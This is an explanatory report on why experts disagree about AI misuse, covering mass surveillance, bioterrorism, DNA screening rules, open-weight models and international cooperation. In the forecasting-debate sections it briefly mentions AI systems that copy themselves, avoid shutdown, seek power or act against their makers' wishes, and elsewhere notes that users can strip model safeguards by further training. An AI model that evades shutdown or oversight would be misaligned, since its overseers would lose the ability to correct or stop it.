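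People who think the law has fallen behind don't consider promises from a company or the government enough. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a comment quoted by TechRadar that the company's original contract left open new ways for AI to enable *legal* surveillance. He said that the updated language addresses this, but that the world shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in court (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026).

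### Was anyone planning it?

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and that this would be illegal. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes similar assurances from OpenAI. Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, said the department had not asked the company to help analyze bulk data on Americans. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do it.

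Parnell's statement and the reports about Michael's request can both be true if the department doesn't regard analysing bought data as mass surveillance. Barak was describing what the department had asked of OpenAI, not of Anthropic. Mulligan's claim is harder to reconcile with the government's earlier position that buying such data is legal. Transformer objects that the government has previously stretched "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programmes.

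If the department had neither the plan nor the authority, it would have given up very little by promising not to do it. It may still have refused Anthropic on principle, because it didn't want any supplier to have a veto. Three days after the talks failed, it accepted a similar promise in OpenAI's contract, which suggests that it didn't object to the subject. But that promise was worded more weakly, which may have made it easier to accept, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

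### The case for using the data

Government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence agencies will fall behind if they don't use openly available data about adversaries, according to The Spokesman-Review. OpenAI also argues that the people defending the country should have the best tools. A foreign spy in the United States leaves the same kinds of records as everyone else, so an agency may have to search through many innocent people's data to find the spy.

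Anthropic's proposed limit could have prevented some of this work. Dataconomy's *Anthropic resumes $200 million US Defense Department contract talks* describes the disputed clause as a ban on the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which would apply whether the government was searching for spies or for critics. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, so he and Michael disagree mainly about how much data on Americans such work may include.

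One compromise would let analysts search data the government has bought about a named suspect if a judge approves. This would protect most people and still help with many investigations. But agencies analyse data in bulk mainly to find suspects they don't yet know about, and the compromise wouldn't help them do that.

### Who defines misuse?

Experts disagree about the risk of bioterrorism, but they agree that someone who releases a deadly virus to kill people does wrong. With surveillance, the possible wrongdoer is a government, which may also write the law, interpret it in secret and choose the AI supplier.

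Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records on ten million citizens and uses AI to list the 5,000 who most often attend protests. Three experts could accept these facts and still disagree about whether the agency misused AI, because they apply different tests.

| Test for misuse | Who applies it | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks the law | Courts | Disputed, since the government considers the purchase legal |
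| It breaks the supplier's terms | The AI company | Yes under Anthropic's terms, and probably under OpenAI's revised ones |
| It violates people's rights, whatever the law | Nobody with agreed authority | Yes for many civil liberties advocates |

The legal test is the easiest to defend in a democracy with independent courts, but a dictatorship could pass it by legalising everything it did. If the test is the supplier's terms, the answer can differ from company to company. The dictatorship's surveillance can count as misuse under a rights test, but people disagree about which rights matter and how much safety is worth giving up for them.

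OpenAI says in a published Q&A, quoted in drew337494's *Perfectly Transparent*, that the contract refers to surveillance law as it stands today, so the government couldn't permit more uses by loosening the law. This is a sensible precaution, though the department could still negotiate a new contract or switch to another company.

The surveillance limits in both companies' terms protect only Americans, so they would not stop an American agency from using AI to analyse the movements of millions of Germans. A German expert might call that mass surveillance, while Amodei and Hegseth could both regard it as legitimate foreign intelligence.

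## How much of the disagreement comes from evidence, and how much from interests and values?

Most experts on AI misuse can read the same studies, so unequal access to evidence explains little of their disagreement. They differ more in how quickly they expect AI to change society, how much proof they want before governments act, and which harms they put first. Interests influence what companies and their critics say in public, but we can't tell from those interests who is right. Debate alone does little to bring the sides together. When 22 people who disagreed about AI risk debated for eight weeks, their views changed only slightly, whereas more than half of the epidemic forecasters revised their estimates after Active Site's laboratory trial.

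### Is AI a normal technology?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades. A new AI method has little effect until companies have built products with it and other organisations have changed how they work. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after the first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

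Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI models is a poor defence against misuse, because a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster. They would rather stop attackers at later stages, using email filters to block fraud and checks on biological orders and materials to prevent bioterrorism. They call this strategy resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI. They expect bioterrorists to find some use for language models, but consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

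They worry more about surveillance. If AI is a normal technology, they write, harms such as mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule become far more important than sudden catastrophes, because these harms come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests. The same view of AI's future can therefore make bioterrorism seem less urgent and mass surveillance more urgent.

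In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), forecasters who expect much faster progress replied that AI would start improving itself within two to ten years and soon overcome most such limits. They also think the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI systems that predict sepsis, but in a study the forecasters cite, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions.

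Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the slow adoption of AI by cautious users such as hospitals offers no protection against terrorists. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson questioned their framework in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed with them about jobs but thought that AI's unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary government action. They answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* that their argument about slow adoption concerns the economy, and that the risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

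Slow adoption of AI might give people some protection from surveillance, since a secret police force is a bureaucracy that has to buy systems, train staff and connect old databases. But it wouldn't protect them for long if the police could simply give their existing files to a general-purpose model.

### What 2026 changed

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework but now state more clearly what would overturn it. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said it holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. In November they and a colleague announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, but they still think the speed at which people and organisations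 change will limit AI's effects. They also report that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, based on expert reviewers' clear rejection of papers the agents wrote.

This is mostly a change of emphasis. In 2025 the two already accepted that AI's abilities would probably keep growing, though they gave several reasons why research might slow down. One of their 2025 predictions now looks doubtful. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, but by September 2026 the best models were almost as accurate as superforecasters.

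Rapid technical progress can't settle the argument by itself, because both camps now expect it. They disagree about what happens after a capable model comes out. Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reach similar policies from the opposite premise, that AI is not normal. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike anything before it. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy because AI is not normal. Adversaries will use AI to attack, it argues, so defenders must not slow down.

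It's harder to find a compromise on who should have access to powerful models. Making them widely available gives more defenders good tools and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about how controllable AI is, the same policy makes a dangerous system impossible to recall. They admit this and recommend pursuing such policies cautiously while preparing to change course.

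### How much proof should it take?

In 1986 engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. NASA launched anyway, and seven people died. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) uses the case to argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before taking a warning seriously. The engineers had no large statistical trials to prove their point, and decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgements.

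One objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. The paper answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for someone who believes in a 20% chance of catastrophe, but it is weaker for bioterrorism, where the median forecast is 0.3% a year and includes epidemics that have nothing to do with AI.

A government that takes a warning seriously still has to decide how much to spend. Suppose two officials are considering a screening programme that costs $100 million a year and would prevent a tenth of all human-caused epidemics. Both would pay $10 million to save a life, and both assume that an epidemic kills 100,000 people. The first official puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1%, so the programme would save an average of 100 lives a year and be worth $1 billion a year. The second puts the risk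 at 0.005%, so it would be worth only $5 million a year. The middle half of the forecasts runs from 0.005% to 1%. The officials have the same values and the same standard of proof, so better evidence could bring them to agree.

Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates often assume the risks are big enough to matter, but that participants hardly ever say what probability they are assuming.

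Some of the numbers may also mean different things. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One side has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. Similarly, an expert who counts only known routes to an epidemic will give a much lower number than one who counts every route that might exist, even if both know the same facts.

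Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI risk because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models. They want a stronger justification for measures that take effect before anyone has demonstrated harm, that burden companies and users instead of attackers, or that bypass normal lawmaking. Their position is partly moral, because they believe a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

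The AI Futures Project's forecasters reply that people who demand proof often end up treating uncertainty as safety. They recall early March 2020, when some commentators extrapolated the spread of COVID and others thought a global disaster too speculative to worry about. They admit they could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. Their criticism also targets what Narayanan and Kapoor call "speculative" risk, by which the two mainly mean AI acting against its makers' wishes. The two call the risk of bioweapons real.

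*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* warns that independent groups of specialists reviewing the same project could reach radically different conclusions about how to manage its risks, even after discussing it and hearing from the researchers. They may disagree because they know different things about the possible harm, or because they tolerate different amounts of risk. Better background information would help only with the first.

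Surveillance is a good test of whether people apply their standard of proof consistently. An intelligence agency that wants to search everyone's location records before it knows of any plot is asking for precaution against an unproven danger. So is a campaigner who wants to ban such searches before any elected government has used them to crush its opponents. Someone who demands proof from only one of them isn't following a general rule about evidence, and may trust the other more.

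### Who gains from alarm?

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful to investors and to encourage strict safety rules, which a large company can afford more easily than a small rival. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, made this kind of accusation in November 2025 after Anthropic reported a hacking campaign that relied heavily on Claude. He wrote that people seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made a similar accusation in 2023 about warnings of human extinction. Neither was talking specifically about bioterrorism.

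The opposite accusation is that people who sell AI or invest in it play down the danger to avoid regulation. That accusation is just as plausible, because a company can lose sales if it has to delay a model or block some of its uses.

The same behaviour can often be explained by either sincere concern or self-interest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, from July 2026, reports that almost all the AI leaders its journalists ask in private name a killer pathogen as the risk that worries them most. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter calling for more safeguards against AI-derived bioweapons. They may have signed because they were afraid, but such a letter might also give their companies an advantage over smaller developers of open-weight models, though no obvious advantage over one another. Private remarks to journalists aren't a perfect test of sincerity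 either.

It's easy to find a motive for almost anyone, but a motive doesn't show whether a chatbot can help someone grow a virus. According to Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, Bill Gates thinks AI crossed danger thresholds for biological and cyber threats early in 2026, and calls it "insane" to let the industry regulate itself. A sceptic could point out that he co-founded Microsoft, which has a large stake in AI, and an admirer that he has spent decades funding work on infectious diseases.

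A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, we should ignore the warning and look for other evidence, rather than conclude that there is no danger.

Actions that go against the speaker's interests are more informative. Anthropic lost government business by refusing to allow mass surveillance of Americans, which suggests that its leaders meant what they said, though they could still be wrong. Active Site's trial is better evidence about the danger itself, because the team published a result that contradicted its expectations.

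Each camp also includes both self-interested and principled members. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that opponents of a Californian AI safety bill in 2024 included companies protecting themselves and scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority. A supporter who noticed only the companies would have left the scholars' objection unanswered.

### Well-known figures on the two scenarios

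Dario Amodei fears both bioterrorism and mass surveillance, but worries more about misuse of AI by the powerful than by terrorists. In his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's physics prize, said that authoritarian governments were already using AI for surveillance and that it might soon be used to create terrible new viruses.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, doesn't list surveillance under malicious use, but a joint report isn't a statement of his personal priorities. LeCun's and Ng's accusations are about who benefits from warnings and regulation, and someone could accept them and still fear bioterrorism or mass surveillance.

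Experts' financial interests predict these positions poorly. Amodei runs an AI company and Hinton left Google in 2023, yet both warn about engineered viruses and surveillance.

### Does talk of catastrophe hide present harms?

Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in 2023 that talk of hypothetical future AI draws attention away from harms that companies are causing now, such as the exploitation of workers. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker similarly argued in 2024 that the focus on whether AI could help someone build biological and other weapons had obscured its existing military use for surveillance and choosing targets. If they are right, concern about bioterrorism, the less certain of the two scenarios, is drawing attention away from surveillance.

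The complaint is still common. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) wrote in September that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" that month's public and policy debate about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes a "mirage" view of AI, whose supporters think that the technology is overhyped and that one of its risks is distracting policymakers.

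Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made them more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate risks than catastrophic ones.

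This is good evidence that the public can worry about two things at once. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the evidence doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A newspaper reader can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year and devotes six to bioweapons has only four left for everything else. To test this version of the argument, researchers would have to compare hearings, grants and staff before and after a wave of alarming news.

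*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions some critics' claim that talk of catastrophe caused the boom in AI investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the boom, which then led to more fear. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms.

The argument works less well against people who fear surveillance, because the harm they predict would extend one that already exists. Precautions against bioterrorism could also make surveillance worse. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about safety measures that would give a chatbot more personal data, such as someone's search history, to help it judge whether a request is malicious. A biosecurity expert might consider this a sensible check, while a privacy campaigner might object to another company reading people's private records.

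### Eight weeks of debate

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree about AI risk. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read background material, debated online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Their main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

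| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
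| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but not necessarily because of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

Each group of participants could summarise the other's arguments well, so they didn't simply misunderstand one another. Both groups agreed that very capable AI was coming. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent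 species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

The debate was about AI in general, so it's only indirect evidence about misuse. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so neither a terrorist epidemic that killed ten million people nor a permanent dictatorship with a working economy would have counted. The institute had also chosen people who strongly disagreed, and it recruited many of the concerned participants through the effective altruism movement. More typical experts might have changed their views more.

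People whose forecasts differ widely don't always differ widely on policy. One sceptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were far too high. Another said that sceptics regard 1% as a high risk.

### Why a trial changed more minds

The participants looked for a question that they would know the answer to by 2030 and that would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

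The expected effect is small partly because a surprising answer is, by definition, unlikely. The institute gives an example of a fairly informative question for someone who puts the risk at 25%. One answer, which they think has only a 20% chance, would lower their estimate to 6.2%. The other would raise it to 29.7%. The two groups also wanted to know different things. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the concerned group's best questions were mostly about making AI do what people want, whereas the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

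Active Site's trial had several advantages over a debate. The forecasters had all predicted its result beforehand, so they couldn't easily decide afterwards that they had expected it. The result came within months, and most of them were wrong in the same direction. It also gave them a new fact, while the debaters mainly exchanged arguments they already knew. The sceptics in the debate had said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds and that theoretical arguments wouldn't, so it isn't surprising that eight weeks of mostly theoretical argument didn't.

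The comparison isn't a fair test of the two methods, because the people and questions were different. The trial concerned a risk in 2028, not the fate of humanity by 2100. Its forecasters also saw one another's estimates, and nearly half of those who answered again didn't change theirs.

Scientists in other fields have had mixed results when they worked with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. One participant explained that the joint studies had shown the conditions under which each side's intuition was correct. A similar result would be useful in the debate over bioterrorism, where AI may help a trained biologist much more than a novice.

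In the surveillance debate, two experts could jointly measure how much AI speeds up the search for government critics, accept the result, and still disagree about whether an elected government should be allowed to use AI this way.

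## How much international cooperation does each view call for?

Experts who fear an AI-assisted epidemic have more reason to want international agreements than experts who fear surveillance by their own government. A country can't keep out a contagious virus by regulating only its own laboratories, but it can restrain its own police alone. How far an agreement should go also depends on who is most likely to misuse AI, since rules for companies may stop amateurs but do little about a state's own weapons programme. Even well-informed governments can disagree about whether to join, because whether a safeguard is worth its cost can depend on which expert's estimate of the risk they accept.

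### A ladder with four rungs

International cooperation on AI misuse can be divided into four levels. At the lowest, each country acts alone, for example by regulating the DNA suppliers on its own territory. At the second, governments share information about outbreaks and plots, and test AI models together. At the third, they agree on common minimum standards, which each country enforces at home. The highest level is a binding treaty with verification, which lets outsiders check whether a country is keeping its promises.

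| Main view | Cooperation that follows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds little to the risk of bioterrorism | Shared information | Natural epidemics already justify it |
| AI could enable amateurs to make a pathogen | Common minimum standards | Amateurs need products that they can order or download from abroad |
| Trained scientists could make worse pathogens | Common standards and joint testing of biological design tools | The tools and their users are in many countries |
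| State weapons programmes are the main danger | A treaty with verification | A government can exempt its own laboratories from rules that it enforces itself |
| Lawful surveillance is legitimate | National action | Courts and voters supervise it |
| One's own government may abuse surveillance | National limits, backed by human rights law | The limits protect citizens even if no other country adopts them |
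| Dictatorships buy surveillance technology abroad | Common export rules | A buyer can turn to another seller |
| AI could make a dictatorship permanent | A treaty in theory, export controls in practice | The dictatorship has little reason to sign |

Someone who thinks the risk is high won't necessarily support the strongest forms of international cooperation. They may fear state weapons programmes greatly but still oppose a treaty, because much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, and inspectors may not be able to tell which a laboratory is making. Someone who thinks an attack is very unlikely may still support common standards if they cost almost nothing.

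### Is one careless supplier enough?

A virus released in one country can reach others within days, and an attacker can order DNA or download an AI model from abroad. Every country therefore depends on precautions it doesn't control. If this is a pure weakest-link problem, screening by 199 out of 200 DNA suppliers gives no protection, because the attacker will use the one that doesn't screen.

The most detailed reply is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the think tank IFP and written by employees of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. It argues that an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it. But a terrorist may be harder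 to deter than a car thief, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

In IFP's model of an attacker's choices, screening by 10% or 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once more than 50% to 60% of them screen. IFP proposes a target of 80% by 2030. A simpler calculation shows why coverage matters and what else has to work. It assumes that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, that the attacker chooses suppliers at random, and that each blocked order has a 50% chance of leading to his arrest. He keeps trying until he gets the DNA or is arrested.

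| Suppliers that screen | Attacker's chance of getting the DNA |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |

The attacker would eventually succeed in all three cases if the police never followed up on blocked orders. When the supplier and the attacker are in different countries, somebody must pass the report of a blocked order across the border, so common standards work much better if governments also share information. The attacker would also succeed if he could identify a supplier that doesn't screen orders, so IFP warns against publishing lists of companies that do.

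IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, of which 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Even if every supplier outside China screened, that would be only 67% of suppliers. Reaching 80% would also require about two fifths of the Chinese suppliers to screen. Some already do, and many of those that don't are probably small. Zhang (2025), in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, puts the Chinese market for DNA synthesis at 0.9 billion yuan in 2023, about an eighth of the world total.

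### Who has to screen DNA orders?

As of November 2026, none of the three largest supplier jurisdictions requires all its suppliers to screen.

| Place | State of the rules |
|---|---|
| China | Voluntary screening by leading companies |
| United States | Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, with full effect from October 2027 |
| European Union | The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but it is not yet law |
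| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024, with a law under consideration |
| New Zealand | Legislation introduced |

The United States has gone furthest of the three. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Certified suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a screening tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

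Private laboratories and companies that take no federal research money can still buy from any supplier. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the rules but criticises the exemption for short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and does nothing about synthesizers already in use. Certification is also in tension with IFP's advice about secrecy, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker may be able to find out too.

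The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require screening and reporting for benchtop synthesizers and high-risk products, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Health ministers did not debate it until June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The UK government justified its voluntary guidance by saying that easier access to synthetic DNA might slightly increase the risk of accidents and misuse. By August 2026, its ministers were considering a law because officials had become more worried about AI, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

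DNA companies that screen orders have a commercial reason to want a law. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a summary of a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, describes how less careful competitors can offer lower prices and faster service. Several American DNA companies signed the June 2026 open letter that asked Congress to make screening and recordkeeping compulsory. So did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

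Sayash Kapoor is the more surprising signatory, because he considers AI a normal technology and opposes most restrictions on models. People with such different views could sign the letter, published in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), because it calls the evidence on present-day risk "genuinely mixed" and states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Checking DNA orders is also the kind of later-stage defence that Kapoor prefers.

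The letter calls only for national action, but an American rule can also influence foreign suppliers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a new treaty. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) relies on an existing treaty, arguing that member states already have a duty to control synthetic DNA and should introduce screening to fulfil it. States that disagree with this reading would still need to be persuaded.

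### Should governments restrict open-weight models?

Open-weight models are closer to a pure weakest-link problem than DNA synthesis is. A DNA company that learns of a danger can refuse the next order, but an AI company can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Attackers everywhere can use a model released in one country, and unlike attackers ordering DNA, they don't have to guess which supplier is careless.

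*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licences aren't much of a barrier either. Meta prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people connected with the Chinese military allegedly used them. Safeguards on biological design tools can also be undone. The developers of Evo, one such tool, left dangerous viral data out of its training, but CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* notes that users were able to put such data back.

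Opponents of restrictions argue that researchers, small companies and defenders need models they can inspect and adapt. Özcan and colleagues mention a surge of software contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which may partly reflect free access to AI tools. They admit that few studies have directly measured the economic benefits of open-weight models. People who fear concentrated power have another reason to keep models open, although a government can use an open model for surveillance that a company's own service would refuse to assist.

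One country's ban on releasing open-weight models would do little if companies elsewhere kept releasing equally capable ones. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to the best closed ones. An effective restriction would therefore need the agreement of at least the United States and China, and probably of every other country with a leading developer. Experts who think chatbots add little to what is already on the internet see no reason to take on such a difficult negotiation. Those who expect models to help amateurs carry out bioterrorism may think the effort worthwhile even if it only delayed the threat.

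The delay could help if governments used it to build defences. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones. The American screening policy will take 340 days, or about 11 months, to come fully into force. If a dangerous ability appeared in a closed model today and an open-weight model matched it in five months, the open-weight model's release would have to be delayed by about six months for the policy to be fully in force first.

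Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise: developers may release a model openly only if tests show that the risks are manageable. Most models would presumably pass. Governments would need a common standard, because otherwise one company could publish a model that another considered too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues found no such standard in the United States, the EU, the UK or China in 2025. The tests would also have to anticipate what other people might do to the model after its release. Regulators could always demand more proof before allowing a release, but they would have no way to correct the mistake if they were too lenient.

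### When is a safeguard worth its cost?

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of an epidemic that would cause $1 trillion in damage. These numbers are illustrative, but the damage figure is plausible, since COVID-19 cost the American economy alone trillions of dollars, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). The measure's expected yearly benefit is half the original yearly risk times $1 trillion, which equals its cost when that risk is 0.2%.

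| Yearly risk without the measure | Expected benefit per year | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | $25 million | −$975 million |
| 0.2% | $1 billion | $0 |
| 0.3% | $1.5 billion | $500 million |
| 1% | $5 billion | $4 billion |

The middle half of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005% to 1%, so the threshold lies well inside that range. Two governments that consult equally good experts could therefore make opposite decisions about joining.

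They could also disagree about how well the measure works. If it reduces the risk by a tenth instead of a half, it is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1% a year. A government that counted deaths as well as economic damage would accept a lower threshold.

Real cost-benefit studies also depend heavily on the estimated risk. IFP reports that compulsory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies annual costs of about £60 million. If the benefits are proportional to the risk, they would still exceed the costs if the risk were slightly less than a third of what the study assumed. That margin is comfortable for most public policies but small compared with the spread of the epidemic forecasts. A sceptic who thinks the risk is far lower could therefore accept the rest of the analysis and still oppose the law.

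### The most sceptical indispensable state

An agreement can go only as far as the most sceptical country it needs will accept. Suppose a measure works only if three countries take part. One wants a treaty with inspections, another would accept common standards, and the third is willing only to share information. Unless someone changes their mind, all three will agree only to share information. The other two can adopt common standards between themselves, but the standards won't work without the third.

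A country whose help isn't essential may instead be tempted to let the others pay. Suppose it would bear a tenth of the damage from the $1 trillion epidemic and is supposed to pay a tenth of the measure's cost, or $100 million a year. If the measure fails without this country, joining is worth the money when the yearly chance of the epidemic is above the usual 0.2%. But if the other countries can reduce the risk by 45% on their own, and this one would only raise that to 50%, joining is worth the money only when the chance is above 2%. Even a government that is quite worried about epidemics might therefore decide not to join.

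Side payments can help when countries disagree about the size of the risk. Suppose the indispensable country again bears a tenth of the costs and damage, but its government believes the yearly risk is 0.05%. It expects a benefit of $25 million for its $100 million, so it refuses. The other countries believe the risk is 0.3% and expect to gain $450 million a year after paying their share. They can offer the sceptic $80 million, and every country will then consider the deal worthwhile without changing its estimate of the risk.

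The drawback is that a government could exaggerate its doubts to get a larger payment. Voters may also object to paying a rival to do something that protects the rival's own citizens. But the payments for DNA screening needn't be large. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI. At those prices, a million checks would cost about $14 million with human reviewers or $1.2 million with AI. Wealthy countries could easily pay for checks in the low- and middle-income countries where many suppliers have no legal duty to screen (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

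Money would be much less persuasive in a negotiation over open-weight models. A government that considers AI essential to its economic and military strength won't give up an advantage for a few hundred million dollars. It might accept access to chips or a matching promise from its rival, but the rival would then need a way to check that the government was keeping its promise.

A partial coalition can also give sceptics a reason to cooperate. If the United States and the EU bought DNA only from suppliers that screen all their customers, a foreign supplier would lose business by refusing to screen, whatever its government thought about bioterrorism. This pressure would have little effect on a supplier that sells only in its own country. For open-weight models, a coalition that left out even one leading developer would gain at most the time that developer needed to catch up.

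### Why surveillance is different

Protection from domestic surveillance depends less on other countries than protection from bioterrorism does. If a democracy stops its police from searching everyone's location records, its citizens are better protected even if no other country follows. An expert who mainly fears abuse at home can therefore start with national law, such as a warrant requirement for data the government buys.

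International cooperation becomes more useful when agencies watch foreigners, whom the limits in OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts don't protect. Two allied governments that each protected only their own citizens could analyse each other's populations and exchange the results. A common rule against such exchanges would close that gap, though the agencies would say they need to share intelligence about terrorists.

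Human rights law offers a basis for common rules. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, but it doesn't define how much AI analysis of lawfully acquired data is arbitrary. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Human rights law can help citizens where courts are independent, but elsewhere it mostly gives critics a standard to cite.

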